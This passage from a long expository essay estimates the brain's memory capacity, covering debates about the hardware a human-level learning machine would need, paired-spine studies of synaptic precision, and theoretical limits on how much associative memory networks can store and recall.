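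Byrnes and the reader who had raised the point about preparing information argued over a mathematical version of this. The reader mentioned neural tangent kernel theory, which describes how a network with infinitely many units would learn. Byrnes noted that mathematicians can do the calculation without infinite memory, and he guessed that a learner could also update a compressed store directly. The reader answered that training by this method compares every example with every other, so the time it takes grows with the square of the number of examples. A million examples require a trillion comparisons. A finite machine can therefore imitate unlimited capacity, but only for small amounts of data.

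Byrnes's main reply is that learning is rare, because he thinks the cortex changes only where something is surprising or confusing. He guesses that at most 1% of the signals crossing synapses lead to a change. But he also estimates that the brain sends 10^13 to 10^14 such signals a second, so 1% would be 10^11 to 10^12 updates a second. If each update read and rewrote a single byte, together they would take between a fifth and twice the full bandwidth of an RTX 4090, and the scores would have to be in its memory. His reply works only if updates are much rarer than 1% of signals or the machine can postpone them.

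Putting the updates off looks feasible. A machine could save its surprising experiences during the day and update the scores in order at night. Ten drives of 10 terabytes each, running at 5 gigabytes a second, could read and rewrite 100 terabytes in a little over an hour. The full set of hypotheses would then need cheap bulk storage but hardly any running memory. But people often learn from a single event and use the lesson minutes later, so the machine would also need some quick way to learn during the day.

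Learning might also need more than one number per synapse. In a reply to Byrnes on X, the AI researcher known as Davidad estimated that each synapse needs about 1,000 operations a second, compared with Byrnes's figure of about one. He pictures roughly ten interacting quantities in each small compartment of a neuron, changing about 100 times a second, and says his estimate would be much lower without learning and memory. He was estimating computation, but storing ten one-byte quantities for each of 10^14 synapses would take a petabyte of running memory. A machine would need these quantities only if it had to learn the way the brain does.

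### What would decide the question

To establish the argument from speed, Cannell would have to show how steep the trade-off between memory and computation is for human abilities. He could compare a compact system with an equally skilled sparse one, and measure how much extra memory the sparse one uses and how much computation it saves. A tenfold difference in memory would raise Byrnes's 100 gigabytes to one terabyte. Reaching 100 terabytes would take a thousandfold difference, and even then the argument would hold only if the compact system were too slow on hardware that people can buy.

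Byrnes would have to produce a compact system that keeps learning. GPT-3 doesn't settle this, because its parameters stop changing when training ends and it needed far more text than a person ever reads. A machine with 100 gigabytes of running memory that learned an unfamiliar trade about as quickly as a human apprentice would be convincing evidence. If it also needed 100 terabytes on ordinary drives to do this, Cannell would be right that learning needs the extra capacity, but the machine could still fit in a home.

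## How many strengths one synapse can hold

The estimate of 59 terabytes for the brain's storage capacity assumes 4.7 bits per synapse, or 26 distinguishable strengths. A synapse's strength varies continuously, so the number of distinguishable strengths depends on how precisely the brain sets it. A 60-fold range of strengths would hold about 200 levels if the same experience always left a synapse within 1% of the same strength, but only about three if it could leave the synapse anywhere from half to double that strength.

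Two synapses in the brain sometimes go through the same history, so they can be compared to see how closely the results agree. This is useful because nobody can put a single synapse through the same history twice.

### A natural experiment in rat brains

In the hippocampus, a region important for forming memories, most synapses that excite a neuron sit on spines. These are tiny knobs on the dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives its signals. Occasionally one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both receive the same spikes and act on the same cell. If past activity determines a synapse's strength, the two should be equally strong, and any difference between them shows how imprecisely that activity sets strength.

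Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, looked for such pairs in electron microscope images of the CA1 region of the rat hippocampus. One block of tissue, 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), contained 449 synapses and ten usable pairs. They found seven more in tissue from two other rats. They couldn't measure a synapse's strength in preserved tissue, so they compared the volumes of the spine heads, which earlier experiments had found to increase with strength.

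The heads in each pair were nearly the same size. The median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.083, so the larger head was typically about 18% bigger than the smaller one. When one axon contacted two different dendrites, the coefficient was 0.39, and the larger head was typically more than twice the size of the smaller. Bartol and colleagues calculated that 17 random pairs would match as well as the real ones only once in 5,000 attempts. Small spines matched as precisely as large ones.

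### From 8% variation to 4.7 bits

The largest spine heads were about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Because the variation is proportional to size, the levels must be a constant ratio apart. If each level extends 0.083 on either side of its center on a natural logarithmic scale, it is about 0.166 wide. The natural logarithm of 60 is 4.09, so the range holds about 25 levels (4.09 / 0.166).

The published calculation is slightly more exact. It spaces the levels so that 69% of the spines set to a given level would fall within that level's interval. For a bell curve, this means extending the interval 1.015 standard deviations to either side:

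N = ln(60) / ln(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) = 26.3

The logarithm of 26.3 to base 2 is 4.7, which gives the number of bits.

The 69% criterion comes from research on perception and is lenient for a memory. Nearly a third of the spines would fall in a neighbouring interval, so anyone reading their sizes would assign them to the wrong level. If these errors are split equally between the levels above and below, they reduce the information per synapse by about 1.2 bits, to 3.5, which is closer to what a reader could recover.

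Bartol and colleagues describe 4.7 bits as a minimum, because measurement errors make the spines in a pair look less alike than they are. The effect is probably small, since two people measured each spine in the main block twice and the median error was only about 1%. Even if the true variation were half the measured value, the formula would give 5.7 bits, only one bit more.

### Precise sizes from unreliable signals

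This precision is surprising because synapses transmit unreliably. A synapse may release its chemical signal in response to only one in ten spikes, or one in two. Two synapses that receive the same spikes will therefore transmit different ones.

The proposed explanation is that a spine adjusts its size to its average activity over several minutes. If a synapse releases its signal with probability p, then after n spikes the expected number of releases is np, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative variation, which shrinks as n grows. To reduce it to 0.083, the synapse needs (1 − p)/(p × 0.083²) spikes:

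| Probability of release | Spikes needed | Time at 1 spike a second | Time at 25 spikes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,306 | 21.8 minutes | 52 seconds |
| 0.2 | 581 | 9.7 minutes | 23 seconds |
| 0.5 | 145 | 2.4 minutes | 6 seconds |

These times are minimums, because the calculation leaves out other sources of noise, such as the random opening of receptors on the receiving side. A spine has chemistry slow enough to average signals over such times, since an enzyme called CaMKII adds up calcium signals over minutes to hours and helps start the changes that enlarge the spine. The study's evidence for this averaging is indirect, because it comes from the match between paired spines.

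Unreliable release also makes a synapse's strength hard to read. At a release probability of 0.2, four spikes out of five have no effect, so a single spike gives very little information about the strength. A neuron that must respond within half a second can't wait for 581 spikes. It can average over many synapses instead, but that gives their combined effect, not the exact strength of each one. A machine might therefore reproduce the neuron's behaviour while storing each strength less precisely than the spine's anatomy does.

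### The same tissue, counted differently

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the main block of tissue with a method that relies less on the extremes of the size range. They sorted 288 spine heads by size and grouped the smallest with every head that differed from it by no more than the two heads in a typical matched pair differ from each other. The first head too large for that group started the next one, and so on up to the largest. This produced 24 groups, with a standard error of 5.4.

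If spines were spread evenly over the 24 groups, each spine's group would carry 4.59 bits of information. The actual spread was somewhat uneven, which reduces this to 4.1 bits, the same as for 17 evenly filled groups.

Unlike the 2015 calculation, this method counts only sizes found among the spines in the sample. Adding one unusually large spine from an older dataset raises the 2015 result from 26 sizes to 39, but raises the new method's result only from 24 groups to 25. The difference is proportionally smaller in bits, since 39 sizes correspond to 5.3 bits and 25 to 4.6.

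The reanalysis also gives the variation within pairs as 0.12 instead of 0.083. The change seems to come from the usual correction for small samples, which Samavat and colleagues applied and which multiplies the standard deviation of two values by about 1.41. Putting 0.12 into the 2015 formula gives 19 sizes, or 4.2 bits.

### Lower figures from another part of the hippocampus

Three years after the original study, most of the same team applied its formula to the dentate gyrus, where most signals from the cortex enter the hippocampus. In *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses*, Bromer, Bartol and colleagues (2018) implanted electrodes in two rats and stimulated one side of the brain in intense bursts, using the other side as the control. Such bursts produce long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in synaptic strength that researchers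 use as a model of learning.

In the control tissue, the formula gave 6.5 sizes, or 2.7 bits. Thirty minutes after the bursts began, the stimulated side had 12.9 sizes, or 3.7 bits. The range of sizes widened from 73-fold to 236-fold, because there were more very small and more very large spines. The variation within pairs fell from 0.46 to 0.26, but with ten control pairs and eight stimulated pairs, the difference was not statistically significant. The wider range alone would have raised the capacity to only about 3 bits.

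Later analyses with the newer method found a similar increase. *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus* (2022) reports five sizes (2 bits) in the control tissue and ten (3 bits) after LTP. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* (Samavat, 2022) reports that the increase lasted at least two hours. If these results are right, a synapse's capacity depends on both its location and its recent activity.

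The control result also shows a problem with the formula. The paired spines in that tissue were no more alike than spines paired at random, which also had a variation of 0.46. The formula would therefore give 2.7 bits for random pairs, even though they have no shared history that their sizes could reflect. This happens because the formula compares the typical difference within a pair with the whole range of sizes, which is always much wider.

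In the same check for CA1, putting the 0.39 for spines on different dendrites into the formula gives seven sizes, or 2.8 bits, so the close match between paired synapses accounts for only 1.9 of the 4.7 bits. The 4.7 bits estimate how many sizes would fit into the range at the observed precision. The evidence that activity determined a spine's size supports only about two bits per synapse in CA1, and no measurable amount in the unstimulated dentate gyrus.

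Bromer and colleagues suggest that two dentate synapses may have different histories even when they share an axon and a dendrite. The receiving cells rarely fire, and when they do, the signal travels back poorly from the cell body into the dendrites, so each synapse may respond mainly to events nearby. In that case, comparing the pairs would not measure synaptic precision in this region, and the true capacity could be higher than 2.7 bits.

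### Spine sizes across mammals

Matched pairs are scarce, but many laboratories have published the average size of spines and how much it varies. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, collected such data for eight kinds of mammal, including mice, rats, macaques, dolphins and humans. They estimated from volumes and surface areas that a spine holds between 1.9 and 3.4 bits, equivalent to about 4 to 10 distinguishable sizes. Their estimate for spine volume in the rat hippocampus was 2.7 to 2.8 bits.

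Their figures are lower mainly because they assumed more noise. They had no pairs of spines from which to measure precision, so they calculated it from random fluctuations in the number of molecules of actin, the protein that gives a spine its shape. For an average volume of 0.1 cubic micrometres, their formula gives a smallest meaningful difference of about 0.033 cubic micrometres, or a third of the average. They also applied this step to every spine, although it is too large to distinguish most small spines from one another. The paired-spine method gives small spines finer steps than large ones.

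The result is sensitive to this assumption. Karbowski and Urban found that a 50% error in the noise can change the number of bits by as much as 40%, so an estimate of 2.7 bits could become anything from 1.6 to 3.8.

Their method also measures how much spines vary, whatever the cause. They conclude that spine volumes are almost as random as possible for their average size. That leaves plenty of room for information, but random sizes that had nothing to do with experience would give the same result. Spine length has the highest figure in their survey, at 4 to 5 bits, yet Bartol and colleagues found that the lengths of the spines' necks did not match well within pairs. Much of the variation in length may therefore be unrelated to the activity a pair shared.

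| Study | Synapses | Source of the noise estimate | Sizes | Bits per synapse (capacity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartol and colleagues | Rat CA1 | 17 pairs | 26 | 4.7 |
| Samavat and colleagues | Rat CA1, same main block | 10 pairs | 24 | 4.1–4.6 |
| Bromer and colleagues | Rat dentate gyrus, control | 10 pairs | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Bromer and colleagues | Rat dentate gyrus, after LTP | 8 pairs | 12.9 | 3.7 |
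| Karbowski and Urban | Several mammals and brain regions | Assumed molecular noise | 4–10 | 1.9–3.4 |

### Few pairs, indirect measurements and changing spines

Seventeen pairs is a small sample, but the number of bits is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable strengths, so even a large error in the measured variation has a modest effect. The variation is estimated at 0.12, and the reanalysis gives it a standard error of 0.046. If the variation is one standard error higher or lower, the 2015 formula gives 3.8 or 4.9 bits.

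Using size as a stand-in for strength is a bigger concern. Several anatomical features do vary together. The CA1 pairs also matched in the area of the dense patch of receptors and other proteins on the receiving side, and in the number of vesicles (packets of chemical signal) ready for release. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics*, which describes software for analysing brain reconstructions, found a strong correlation between the volumes of the spine head and the dense patch. But these measurements all describe a synapse's structure, and its effect on the receiving cell also depends on how likely it is to release its signal and how that likelihood changes during a burst of spikes.

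Bartol and colleagues mention an earlier study of neocortex that measured the probability of release directly. Synapses joining the same two cells had similar probabilities, but these varied about ten times as much as spine heads did. With that much variation, the 2015 formula gives only about four strengths, or two bits. Some of the variation may come from the difficulty of measuring release in living cells, so two bits could be too low.

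Spines also change size spontaneously. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which large fluctuations continued after drugs had blocked the cells' activity. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* (2026) followed spines in CA1 of living mice for 13 days. The size ranking of the spines on a neuron was only moderately consistent over that time.

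The close match in CA1 limits how much of this change can be random. Two spines that fluctuated independently would drift apart in size, so either the fluctuations there are small or ongoing activity corrects them. If activity corrects them, a spine's size may mostly reflect the last few hours or days, and fewer than 4.7 bits would be available for memories that last for years. Some theorists avoid this problem by supposing that a memory depends on the overall pattern of many synapses and can therefore survive while individual spines change or disappear.

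### Evidence for two classes of synapse

Dorkenwald and colleagues raise the possibility that a synapse records only one bit about the activity of the two cells it joins. They mapped 1,960 synapses among 334 neurons of one type in a mouse's visual cortex. In 160 cases, one neuron made exactly two synapses on another, which gave them far more pairs than the hippocampal studies had.

The sizes of these synapses fitted two overlapping classes better than one continuous distribution. A typical spine in the large class had about four and a half times the volume of one in the small class. Both synapses were small in 49% of pairs, both were large in 33%, and the remaining 18% had one of each. If each synapse's class had been independent of its partner's, about 49% of pairs would have been mixed.

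Within each class, however, the sizes of the two synapses in a pair were essentially unrelated. This suggests that shared activity determines whether a synapse is large or small, and that something else causes the finer differences. In that case, a synapse's size would hold at most one bit about the shared activity of its two cells, and the estimate of the brain's memory would fall from 59 terabytes to 12.5.

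Distance may explain the contrast with CA1. Bartol's pairs were within a few micrometres of each other on one dendrite, while half of the pairs in the visual cortex were more than 46.5 micrometres apart, often on different branches. Dorkenwald and colleagues think spontaneous fluctuations cause much of the finer variation, but they allow that signals confined to one neighbourhood of the cell could also adjust the synapses there. If such signals do cause the finer differences, close neighbours would match precisely and distant ones would match only in class, so both studies could be right. The finer differences would then also carry information about local activity.

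The two-class result may not apply to the whole brain. The evidence for two peaks was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the peaks disappeared when the researchers included synapses from other cells. They think this could be because the wider sample mixes cell types with different size distributions.

Limiting each synapse to two strengths would not necessarily make memory much smaller either. In *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, Barrett and van Rossum (2008) calculated that a neuron whose synapses have a limited number of strengths stores about as much information as it would with continuous, unlimited strengths, as long as it has fewer than a certain number of synapses. They consider that number comparable to biological numbers. If they are right, most of a synapse's 4.7 bits of capacity would be unusable in such a network.

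### From rats to people

Human synapses differ from rodent synapses in ways that could affect their capacity. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, a review from December 2025, reports that spines on human cortical neurons are longer and larger in volume. Human neurons in one layer of the cortex also receive an estimated 20,000 to 30,000 excitatory synapses each, compared with about 10,000 in rodents.

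Other recent measurements are consistent with this. *Mouse and human striatal projection neurons compared* found an average spine area of 4.3 square micrometres in humans and 3.1 in mice for cells in the striatum, a region below the cortex. *Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites* reports that spine heads on the outer dendrites of Purkinje cells, which are in the cerebellum, average 0.43 micrometres across in humans and 0.28 in mice. The standard deviation is about half the average in humans and less than a third of it in mice. The absolute sizes are imperfect, according to that paper.

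Larger spines alone don't imply more distinguishable strengths. If every spine in a rat's brain doubled in volume, the largest would still be 60 times the smallest, and the formula would still give 26 sizes. Greater variety in size would add distinguishable strengths only if precision stayed the same. None of these three papers measures how closely paired human synapses match, so they don't show whether a human synapse holds more or less than 4.7 bits.

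Some human synapses transmit more reliably than those of rats. In *Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release*, Molnár, Rózsa and colleagues (2016) found an average of 6.2 signal release sites per synapse in human tissue, compared with 1.6 in rats. If these sites act independently and with the same probability, a human synapse needs about a quarter as many spikes to average out the noise. But these synapses connect to cells that inhibit others, so the finding may not apply to the synapses on spines that the capacity studies measured.

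Differences within one brain may matter as much as differences between species. Estimates for two parts of the rat hippocampus range from 2 to 4.7 bits per synapse. Karbowski and Urban found that spines in the cerebellum are unusually uniform and carry only 35 to 45% of the maximum information for their average size. Applying 4.7 bits to all 10^14 synapses therefore treats one of the most precise populations yet measured as typical.

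### Storage outside synaptic strength

Most neuroscientists think long-term memory depends mainly on synapses, and the brain can change where synapses form as well as how strong they are. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* treats the choice of location as a separate store of information. If a neuron can form a new synapse with any one of 1,000 others, choosing one supplies about 10 bits, roughly twice the 4.7 bits in the synapse's strength. This is an upper limit because it assumes that an ideal observer can inspect every connection directly, and a working network would recover less.

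If experience determines that choice, part of the brain's wiring is learned information. A machine that matched human performance would also have to store that information, or something equivalent, so it would need more memory.

Some information may also depend on combinations of synapses. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* finds, in a mathematical model of memory, that a group of connections can carry more information about the stored data than the total its connections carry individually. For example, two synapses could record a fact by whether their strengths are equal, so that neither strength alone reveals anything. This can't raise the total capacity, because the number of joint states stays the same, but measurements of single synapses could miss some of the stored information.

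A minority of researchers hold the more radical view that some memories are stored in molecules inside the cell, such as RNA or chemical marks on DNA. About 5,500 two-state marks on a neuron's DNA would hold as much as all its synapses do at 4.7 bits each, so there would be enough room. It is hard to explain how a particular experience would change the right marks, and how the cell could read them fast enough to affect its next spike.

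If such a store exists, the number of synapses no longer sets an upper limit on the brain's memory, and a copy of the brain would have to include the molecules. Landauer's estimate of what people remember would stay the same.

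## How much a network of synapses can store and recall

The estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse assumes that someone can measure each synapse separately, as anatomists do under a microscope. A neuron can't do this, because it responds only to the combined effect of its active synapses. Each synapse also takes part in many memories, so when the neuron responds to one memory, the changes left by storing the others act as noise.

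Theorists study these losses in simple artificial networks. They store random patterns of activity, give the network a cue, and count how many patterns it can reproduce. Random patterns can't be compressed, so the number of patterns times the bits in each gives the information recovered. Dividing by the number of synapses gives the information per synapse that the network itself can recall, rather than what could be measured with a microscope. Fusi (2021), in *Memory capacity of neural network models*, treats the information available to an "ideal observer" who knows every synaptic strength as an upper limit on what real circuits can use.

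### Willshaw's on-off synapses

In 1969 David Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Christopher Longuet-Higgins analysed a network whose synapses are either off or on. Every input neuron has a synapse to every output neuron, and all the synapses are initially off. To link an input pattern to an output pattern, the network turns on each synapse that joins an active input to an active output. During recall, an output neuron fires only if it receives a signal from every active input.

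Errors occur when other memories happen to have turned on all the synapses needed to fire a wrong neuron. Suppose there are n neurons on each side, k of them are active in each pattern, and a fraction p of the synapses are on. A wrong neuron fires with probability p^k. Capacity is greatest when half the synapses are on, and keeping errors to about one neuron per recall then requires k to be about log2(n). Each memory uses k² of the n² synapses, so half of them are on after about ln(2) × n²/k² memories. Each output pattern contains roughly k × log2(n) bits, which gives

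bits per synapse = ln(2) × (n²/k²) × k × log2(n) / n² = ln(2) ≈ 0.69

This limit applies to an extremely large network with complete cues. A network with 100,000 neurons on each side and 17 active in each pattern can store about 24 million memories. Each output pattern contains 234 bits, so the network stores 0.56 bits per synapse. Each recall has an average of 0.8 wrong neurons. Activating 24 neurons per pattern makes errors more than a hundred times rarer but lowers the capacity to about 0.38 bits per synapse.

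Other models also lose capacity at realistic sizes. In *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014) required the network to reproduce a pattern exactly and hold it steady. They found that networks of tens of thousands of neurons reached only 20 to 40% of the capacity predicted for infinitely large ones.

### Hopfield's network

John Hopfield's 1982 network recalls a whole stored pattern from part of it. Each neuron is active or inactive with equal probability and connects to every other neuron. Storing a pattern raises the strength of a synapse by one if its two neurons are in the same state and lowers it by one if their states differ.

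When a network of N neurons recalls one of P patterns, the synapses push each neuron towards its correct state with a combined strength of about N. The other patterns add random noise of about √(NP). With 0.14 patterns per neuron, the noise is 37% of the signal, enough to push about one neuron in 250 into the wrong state. Each wrong neuron adds noise to the inputs of the rest. In 1985, Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated that this is about the most patterns the network can store. With more, the errors spread and the network abruptly loses all its memories, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting.

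A network of 1,000 neurons can therefore recall about 140 patterns of 1,000 bits each, or 0.14 bits for each of its million synapses. Recording the strengths takes far more. After 140 patterns, each strength is the sum of 140 steps up or down, which takes about 4.6 bits to record. That is almost exactly the estimated capacity of a synapse in the rat hippocampus, yet the network recovers only 3% of it. (The strengths are the same in both directions, so a computer could store half of them and recover 6%.)

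### Gardner's limit

Hopfield's rule wastes capacity because it changes every synapse for every pattern, even if the network could already recall it. The physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated how much a network could store with the best possible synaptic strengths, regardless of how they were set. A neuron with N synapses can learn up to 2N random associations, each specifying whether it should fire in response to a particular input pattern. Each association stores one bit, so the limit is two bits per synapse.

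A small case shows where the figure of two patterns per synapse comes from. With three synapses and six input patterns, there are 64 ways to choose which patterns should make the neuron fire. Unless the patterns are specially related, the neuron can learn exactly 32 of these choices by adjusting the strengths of its synapses. The proportion is always half when there are two patterns per synapse, and it falls more sharply around that point as the number of synapses grows. A neuron with 1,000 synapses can almost certainly learn 1,800 random associations but almost certainly can't learn 2,200.

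Fusi describes a learning rule, the perceptron algorithm, that finds suitable strengths whenever they exist. It changes the synapses only when the neuron gives the wrong answer. But it has to go through the associations repeatedly, while people remember many things after a single experience. Gardner's limit also assumes that strengths can take any value and that cues contain no errors.

Learning rules that use only the activity of the two joined neurons do less well. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026) reports a peak of 0.64 bits per synapse in a network made of modules. At that peak, the network recalled only half of its patterns without error. To recall nearly all of them, it would have to store fewer patterns, which would lower the bits per synapse.

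### Interference in a network of 1,000 neurons

Interference also limited the later Hopfield simulation that Collins and Jin use as an example. Each memory described a person by 50 properties. Each property had 20 possible values, with one neuron for each value, so a memory activated 50 of the 1,000 neurons and held 216 bits. The network's two-state synapses, about a million in all, had room for 4,500 memories, but recall became noticeably worse at about 250, which is 0.05 bits per synapse.

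Suppose each memory turns on the synapses between its 50 active neurons, as in Willshaw's network. Two neurons that represent different properties are both active in one of every 400 memories. After 250 memories, about 47% of the synapses between such neurons are on. After 4,500, all but about a dozen of these 980,000 synapses are on, and the network can hardly tell one memory from another.

How many memories the network can recall also depends on the cue. If the network stores 250 memories and the cue gives ten of a person's properties, an average of 0.4 wrong values will receive as much support as the correct ones. If the cue gives only five properties, the average rises to nearly 19. With 500 memories, it is about 26 even when the cue gives ten properties. The physical limit of 4,500 doesn't depend on the cue, so it doesn't measure how useful the memory would be to somebody who remembers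 only a few details.

Collins and Jin compare this with a design by Eric Baum, John Moody and Frank Wilczek that gives each memory its own neuron. That neuron has a synapse from each of the 1,000 input neurons and one to each of the 1,000 output neurons. A full cue activates 50 of the inputs the neuron is tuned to, a quarter of a cue activates 12 or 13, and an unrelated memory activates two or three on average. Recall is reliable if the neuron's threshold lies between the numbers for a quarter of a cue and an unrelated memory. With a million synapses, the design stores 500 memories, twice as many as Hopfield's network, because the memories don't share synapses. It needs 500 extra neurons.

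### Learning without stopping

Hopfield's 1982 network lets synaptic strengths grow without limit, which keeps new memories from quickly overwriting old ones. In the early 1990s, a group led by Daniel Amit tried to build an associative memory on a chip, where strengths had to stay within a fixed range. New memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the chip could store almost nothing, and Amit and Stefano Fusi worked out why.

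Suppose each synapse has two strengths, and each new memory resets it with probability q. Resetting a synapse erases whatever it held before. After t more memories, a fraction q(1 − q)^t of the synapses still carry the original memory. With N synapses, random agreement produces noise of about 1/√N, so the memory remains detectable as long as

q(1 − q)^t > 1/√N

If q is one half, a million synapses can retain about nine memories, and a trillion can retain about 19. The number of memories grows only with the logarithm of the number of synapses.

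Synapses can hold many more memories if they are slower to change. They retain the most when q is about 2.7/√N, which lets a million synapses hold about 370 memories. But even a new memory is then only 2.7 times as strong as the noise, compared with 500 times when q is one half, and recalling a weak memory requires a nearly complete cue. Giving each synapse more possible strengths also helps, but Fusi reports that m levels multiply the number of memories by at most m². With 26 levels, the factor is at most 676, and the total still grows only logarithmically.

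*Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength* (2026) reports that limiting synaptic strength reduces the maximum number of memories but prevents catastrophic forgetting, because older memories fade gradually as new ones overwrite them. The network could retrieve more memories when it alternated between learning and "dreaming", in which it runs on activity it generates itself.

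Another way to reduce overwriting is to use few neurons for each memory. If 1% of neurons are active and learning affects only the synapses between them, a new memory changes one synapse in 10,000. The number of memories can then grow almost as fast as the square of the number of neurons, but each memory contains less information. In the Willshaw example with 100,000 neurons, a pattern with 17 active neurons contains 234 bits, while a pattern with half of them active would contain 100,000 bits.

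### Synapses with fast and slow parts

A synapse that changed quickly at first but then protected the change could store strong memories and keep them. The cascade model, which Fusi developed with Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott in 2005, does this with a series of hidden states. A synapse is either weak or strong, but repeated strengthening moves a strong synapse into states in which it is harder to weaken. If it does weaken, it returns to the most changeable state. A memory's strength declines roughly as √N/t, so the memory lasts until t is about √N. It lasts as long as it would with slow synapses but starts out much stronger.

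Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, extended this lifetime by letting fast and slow processes influence each other. They compare a synapse to a row of beakers connected by tubes. The level in the first beaker is the synapse's strength, and learning adds or removes liquid. The change gradually spreads along the row, where each beaker is larger than the last and each tube is narrower. If new learning changes the first beaker's level, flow between the beakers slowly moves it back towards the older value.

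Each beaker has twice the area of the one before, and each tube has half the cross-section, so each beaker's level changes about four times more slowly than the last. In a row of ten, the slowest beaker is about 260,000 times slower than the fastest. Memory strength now declines as √N/√t and falls to the noise level only when t is about N.

How long a memory lasts in a cubic millimetre of cortex, which has 660 million synapses (N), depends heavily on the rule the synapses follow. If each memory involves all of them and a new one arrives every minute, the arbitrary rate in Fusi's review, fast two-state synapses would lose a memory after about 14 minutes. A lifetime of √N minutes is 27 waking days, and a lifetime of N minutes is about 1,900 years. These comparisons ignore constant factors, but even a large constant would not account for the difference between days and centuries.

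The result assumes that the memories are random, that an ideal observer reads the synapses, and that strengthening and weakening nearly balance. Benna and Fusi argue that real memories behave more like random ones after the brain has removed what they share with older memories. They also report that simple circuits that retrieve memories follow the same scaling as the ideal observer, though they may not recover the same number of bits.

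The hidden processes would also take up memory in a simulation. Ten beakers with four distinguishable levels each would take 20 bits per synapse, about four times the 4.7 bits stored in its size. A faithful copy of a brain with such synapses would need those bits. A machine that only matched human performance could instead copy an important memory to a separate place and leave it unchanged, as computers do with files.

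### Why more strengths may add little

Barrett and van Rossum studied how the number of strengths a synapse can have affects one neuron that tells familiar patterns from new ones while continuing to learn. Each pattern can supply at most one bit, because the neuron only answers "familiar" or "new". With two strengths per synapse, few synapses and half the inputs active, each synapse stored 0.115 bits under the best learning rule. Synapses with continuous strengths and no upper limit stored about 0.11 bits each.

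The two-strength neuron does this in a way that would be useless for long-term memory, because every pattern resets all the synapses and the neuron stores only the latest one. If fewer than about 11% of inputs are active, the best rule changes, and the neuron retains older patterns, which fade gradually.

When a neuron has few synapses, interference limits what it can recall, so giving each synapse more possible strengths adds little. Extra strengths help more when the neuron has many synapses, with capacity rising in proportion to the number of strengths before levelling off. Without extra strengths, the neuron's total capacity grows only as the square root of the number of synapses once that number passes a critical value. For two-strength synapses with 0.5% of inputs active, the critical value is close to 10,000, about as many synapses as a neuron in the hippocampus has.

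Barrett and van Rossum varied the learning rule only for synapses with up to eight strengths, so applying their result to 26 strengths is an extrapolation. They also tested the neuron on an easy task. When it had to sort patterns into two categories, its capacity roughly doubled with half the inputs active and rose about fourfold with sparse patterns, but capacity still depended on the number of synapses in the same way.

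If a real neuron works like this model, a machine could record each synapse's strength in one bit and lose little of what the neuron could recall. In a real neuron, though, each branch of a dendrite may process its inputs separately. Barrett and van Rossum note that a branch with several hundred synapses that each have two possible strengths would also be close to the best size for storage.

Irregular spike timing can lower capacity further. *Stochastic synaptic dynamics under learning* (2025) found that theories based only on average firing rates substantially overestimated how many associations a network could recall. The averages leave out the additional synaptic changes that irregular timing causes.

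### Storing information by growing connections

The calculations so far assume that the wiring is fixed. Andreas Knoblauch and colleagues argue in *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* that the brain may store much more by changing which neurons its synapses connect than by changing the synapses' strengths.

Their argument starts from Willshaw's network. A synapse that is still off after learning has no effect on recall, so removing it loses nothing. With 100,000 neurons on each side and five active in each pattern, the network can store about 42 million memories of 76 bits each before recall produces an average of one wrong neuron. At that point a tenth of its 10 billion synapses are on, and it stores 0.32 bits per synapse. Removing the synapses that are off leaves the same information in one billion synapses, or 3.2 bits each. The pruned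 network stores more than half as much as the earlier one with 17 active neurons, using a tenth as many synapses.

Knoblauch and Sommer (2016), in *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex*, report that when a network removes unneeded synapses, the capacity of each remaining synapse can grow with the logarithm of the number of neurons. A network that keeps the same synapses and changes only their strengths stores less than one bit per synapse under the usual Hebbian rules, which strengthen synapses between neurons that are active together. Removing synapses can also help the design with one neuron per memory. Each memory neuron needs only 50 of its 1,000 inputs and 50 of its 1,000 outputs. Removing the others leaves 100 synapses to store 216 bits, or about two bits each.

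Only about 10% of neighbouring pairs of neurons in the cortex are connected, so an adult brain can't begin with every possible connection. In Knoblauch's model, the brain instead keeps growing synapses at random. If a new synapse joins two neurons that must be connected to store a memory, learning makes it permanent. Otherwise it disappears and another grows elsewhere. Given enough time, the synapses gather where they are useful without increasing in number.

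This process requires the brain to reactivate each memory many times while the wiring changes. In the model, either the hippocampus stores new experiences temporarily and replays them to the cortex, or the person encounters the material again. The growth of new synapses between study sessions would also explain why several short sessions often work better than one long one.

In one simulation, researchers stored 25 groups of memories in succession in each of two networks. The network with fixed wiring lost its earlier memories as it filled up, while the one that could rewire kept them but became slower to learn. This shows that rewiring can prevent a sudden collapse, since permanent synapses are no longer available for new memories. The simulation doesn't measure the difference in capacity, because each group contained 12 memories for the fixed network and only four for the other.

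The very high figures also depend on each memory activating very few neurons. If only five neurons out of 100,000 are active, the death of one of them would remove a fifth of the pattern. Knoblauch and Sommer accept that Willshaw's network works best only with extremely small groups of active neurons, and extend their calculations to a different learning rule that works better with larger groups.

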